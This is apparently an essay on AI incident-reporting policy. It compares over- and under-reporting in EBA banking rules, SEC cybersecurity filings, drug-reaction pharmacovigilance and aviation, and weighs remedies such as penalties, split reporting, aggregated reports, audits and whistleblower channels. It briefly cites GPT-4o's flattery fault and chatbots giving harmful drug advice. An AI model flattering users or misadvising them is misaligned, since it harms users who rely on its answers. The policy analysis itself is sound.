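The criterion on reputational impact caused a different kind of over-reporting. The EBA found it very subjective and suspected some firms of "erring on the safe side". The EACB, an association of co-operative banks, explained in its *Response to consultation paper on the draft revised Guidelines* that almost every incident has some effect on reputation, so a firm that can answer only yes or no on the form will answer yes. About 16% of the reported incidents had also been downgraded without the firm ever reclassifying them as non-major.

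The final version of June 2021 narrowed the new criterion to malicious actions. The EBA (2021) estimated that the changes would cut reportable incidents by more than 10%, a modest forecast given how many of the old reports had been trivial. The revised rules took effect in January 2022, four years after the originals.

American companies over-reported for another reason. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to use a special item of Form 8-K to disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors within four business days of deciding that they are material. *Lessons Learned* (2025), by Debevoise, a law firm that tracks these filings, counted 26 companies that had used the item, only nine of which ever identified a material impact.

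Mondaq's *SEC Clarifies Confusion Concerning Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* reports that early filings reflected confusion about when an incident becomes material, and that some companies feared blame for reporting late. Their situation resembles the last row of the table above, since filing was a small burden compared with what they feared would happen if they waited.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) still wanted to receive the surplus filings, but separately from the serious ones. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024), who headed the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use a different item of the same form for incidents that were immaterial or whose materiality they had not yet determined. Reporting them all under the same item could "dilute the value" of the serious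 filings. The division's staff followed up with 14 letters to companies.

The companies did as he asked. Before the statement, 17 companies had used the item for material incidents and six had used the general one. From then until the end of 2024, nine used the material item and 28 used the general one. Allowing for three companies that used both, between four and five companies a month disclosed an incident in each period, so the statement changed which item companies used without much reducing the number of reports. By May 2026, the totals were 29 companies under the material item and 50 under the general one, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

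One case that the SEC staff questioned shows that a report can be unnecessary for one reader but essential for another. Hackers had stolen the call and text records of nearly all of AT&T's customers. AT&T reported the theft under the item for material incidents, although it had not determined whether the theft was likely to affect its finances. The filing may have been premature for investors, but customers are unlikely to have considered it excessive.

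### Drug reactions that never reach the regulator

Medicine offers the best evidence on under-reporting, because researchers can sometimes count the events that nobody reported. The review *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) covered 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers looked intensively for reactions, for instance by monitoring patients, and compared their findings with the reports in the official system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

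Even serious drug reactions often went unreported. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. Nineteen studies that looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug found a median of 85%.

The studies used very different methods, and most are now more than 20 years old, so the 94% is not a fixed rate. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives two examples of how much reporting can vary. Canadian doctors reported only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a potentially fatal reaction that destroys the skin. At one Australian hospital, staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

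Under-reporting is not inevitable either. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. The gap probably exists because a bird in an engine leaves little doubt about what happened, while a rash or a bad night after a long talk with a chatbot has many possible causes.

Surveys of health professionals support this. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 papers on why professionals don't report. Lack of knowledge, including the mistaken belief that only serious reactions need reporting, came up in 86% of the papers, and lack of time or interest in 85%. In 45%, professionals were afraid of looking foolish if they reported only a suspicion, and in 34% they thought it nearly impossible to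 know whether the drug had caused the reaction. Fear of lawsuits appeared in 29%. These are shares of papers, not of professionals, and people may not give their real reasons in a survey. But the findings had changed little since the same group's 2009 review, which suggests that telling people to report more is not enough.

Most of these reports are voluntary. A legal duty on manufacturers brings in more reports, though often late ones. A study in the BMJ examined about 4.4 million reports on medical devices that American regulators received between September 2019 and December 2022. According to MedTech Dive, manufacturers sent 71% within the required 30 days and 9.1%, or about 400,000, after more than 180 days. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a few inspections might have greatly reduced the number. The study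 could not count events that manufacturers never reported. Reports that arrive on time can also be dishonest. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

If harm from the chatbot were reported as rarely as drug reactions are in the median study, the authorities would hear of six or seven of the 110 hospital stays a month. On average, these would include fewer than one of the ten stays that the chatbot caused. The reporting rate may be even lower, because doctors are more likely to ask patients about pills than about chatbots.

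### What a provider gains from a report

Gomez and colleagues write that early signs of danger are visible almost only to AI developers, who have the least incentive to report them. The researchers call this "detection asymmetry" and consider it an argument for mandatory reporting.

When a provider reports a new way for its model to fail, the report benefits users, the authority and competitors, who can check their own models for the same fault. In the cost model, if a report costs the provider 10 and has a total benefit of 50, but the provider's share of that benefit is only 2, the provider will not volunteer the report, even when it is certain that the event is serious.

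The argument has limits, because Gomez and colleagues inferred the weak incentive from developers' position and did not measure it. Providers have sometimes volunteered embarrassing information, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on troubled users. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face break-in, although it was disputable whether it had to. But the victim there was a technology company that could investigate the attack and publish its findings, so silence would have been riskier than when the victim is a patient with a drug reaction.

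Some evidence suggests that legal duties change behaviour. Research that Wei and Heim cite found that consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average in American states that required companies to report breaches to the attorney general. Companies probably took more care once they had to report.

Heavier penalties can close the gap between 2% and 50%, but they can also discourage providers from looking for incidents. With a reporting cost of 10 and a one-in-five chance of discovery, the penalty would have to rise from 100 to 2,500 for the provider to report from 2% upward. A provider facing that penalty might decide not to run the software that finds doubtful cases. It could not report cases it didn't know about, and a penalty for concealing known events would not apply. The duty to look for harm therefore needs its own penalty.

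Under-reporting is also harder to correct than over-reporting. An authority can count the trivial reports it receives and raise the threshold, as the EBA did, but its files don't show which incidents went unreported. This favours starting with a fairly low threshold and revising it on a fixed date. A date sooner than the EBA's four years would be better, since staff who spend that long reading about glitches may stop reading carefully.

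### Reports that admit no fault

Lowering the provider's cost of reporting is one way to bring its threshold closer to the authority's. The EU's Code of Practice already assures companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If such assurances cut the provider's cost from 10 to 4, its threshold would fall from 50% to 20%.

The assurance only partly protects a company that reports. A report that admits no fault can still contain facts useful to a victim's lawyer, and it can still attract bad press. Stronger protection, such as a promise not to penalize a company on the basis of its report, would encourage more reports but could also shield a careless company. This is less of a worry for near misses. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the safety literature that companies and staff who report their own near misses should not be punished, because nobody was harmed.

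Wei and Heim say that anonymous reporting in American aviation succeeded partly because the regulator involved the industry early. Few companies joined the railway version, and some of them left because they thought it ineffective. It would also be hard to offer AI providers anonymity. If an authority published a lesson from "a chatbot with 800 million weekly users", readers would know which provider was involved.

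### Urgent reports and periodic statistics

Another remedy is a split duty, under which providers would report deaths, stolen weights and similar events immediately and the rest as aggregate statistics, perhaps every quarter. The EU's medical-device rules are a precedent for the urgent reports. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, manufacturers have two days to report a serious threat to public health, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents, much like the periods in the Code. The SEC's two items show that companies will use a less urgent channel if there is one.

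Reporting frequent, mild failures as statistics takes almost no work per event. Separate reports on the 40,000 users a month who get a wrong answer about a drug would overwhelm any authority. A single row in a quarterly table would take a few hours to prepare, and would make a rise from 40,000 to 60,000 easy to see.

If some incidents require prompt reports and others only count towards quarterly figures, providers will have a reason to put awkward events in the quarterly figures. The SEC's version requires a company to file again if it later finds that an incident was material, and AI rules would need the same requirement. Quarterly figures also arrive too late for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which lasted less than a week.

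The statistics may not be usable yet. Gomez and colleagues, whose tolerance limits would need regular data of this kind, warn that useful baselines require many recorded events. Few have been recorded so far, and developers keep most of the interaction data private. Gomez and colleagues expect that several developers would have to pool their figures. Until then, early statistics would mainly reflect differences in how companies count events.

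### One report per upstream failure

DORA partly addresses duplicate reports by letting a supplier, under certain conditions, send one aggregated report on behalf of all the financial firms that its failure affected. For AI models, the provider could open a single report for a faulty update and give it a reference number. Each deployer would then add a short entry with the number of its users affected and any harm it knew of. In the example with 5,000 products, the authority would get one full report and 150 short entries instead of 150 full reports.

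This works only if the provider accepts that its model is at fault. A provider could blame the deployer's instructions, and the deployer may be unable to prove otherwise because it often cannot see which version of the model answered. Deployers might also hesitate to tell a powerful supplier about their customers' injuries. They therefore need a way to report directly to the authority, which can merge the entries itself. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office has recently opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

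Merging reports can also hide serious harm. One fault can cause a nuisance in a shopping assistant and an overdose in a hospital, and a combined report with an average severity would obscure the overdose. The short entries should stay separate enough for the authority to find the worst one.

### Audits of what nobody reported

An authority can look for missing reports by checking a sample of the events that a provider recorded but decided not to report. Suppose a provider recorded 10,000 such events in a year, and auditors draw 200 at random and find four that it should have reported. The best estimate is that the provider should have reported 200 of the 10,000, although with a sample this small the true number could be anywhere from about 55 to 500.

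The threat of an audit also lowers the provider's threshold for reporting. If audits raise the chance of discovery from one in five to one in two, the expected penalty rises from 20 to 50, and the provider reports cases at 20% or above, even though the penalty itself hasn't changed. If each report also costs only 4, as with the cheaper reports above, the threshold falls to 8%, and the provider reports the hospital cases, which are at 9%.

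Auditors can only sample what the provider recorded, so providers benefit from keeping poor records unless the rules specify what they must keep. A random sample will also usually miss the rarest events, which may be the worst. Auditors could sample more heavily from conversations about health or weapons, but they would then read some of users' most private messages.

The gap in the records is a reason to look for harm outside the company too. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls for active surveillance of medical devices, which would use data from ordinary medical visits instead of waiting for reports. For chatbots, a few hospitals could ask every patient with a drug reaction whether an AI system had advised them. So few hospitals would see only a small number of cases, and some patients would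 forget or feel embarrassed, but the answers would not depend on any company's willingness to report.

### Reports from users and staff

The AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool in addition to its channel for downstream companies, Mätzler writes. Experience in other fields suggests that extra sources add information even when one source supplies most of it. In an emergency-room study that Wei and Heim cite, staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers identified some that staff had not. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and added information to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere.

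The main problem with letting the public report incidents is volume. If one in 100,000 of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users complained each week, the authority would get 8,000 complaints a week, many about refused requests or poor jokes. It couldn't investigate each one, so it would have to combine them and look for patterns, and have a person quickly check any complaint that mentions a death or an injury.

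Staff send fewer reports but often know much more. An engineer may have seen an internal test that the provider decided not to mention. Wei and Heim note that fear of reprisal keeps people from reporting even through anonymous systems, and the fear is reasonable when only two people saw the result. Anonymity also makes it harder for the authority to ask follow-up questions. Whistleblower reports are therefore most useful for showing auditors where to look, since the provider's own records can then confirm the account without anyone naming the engineer.
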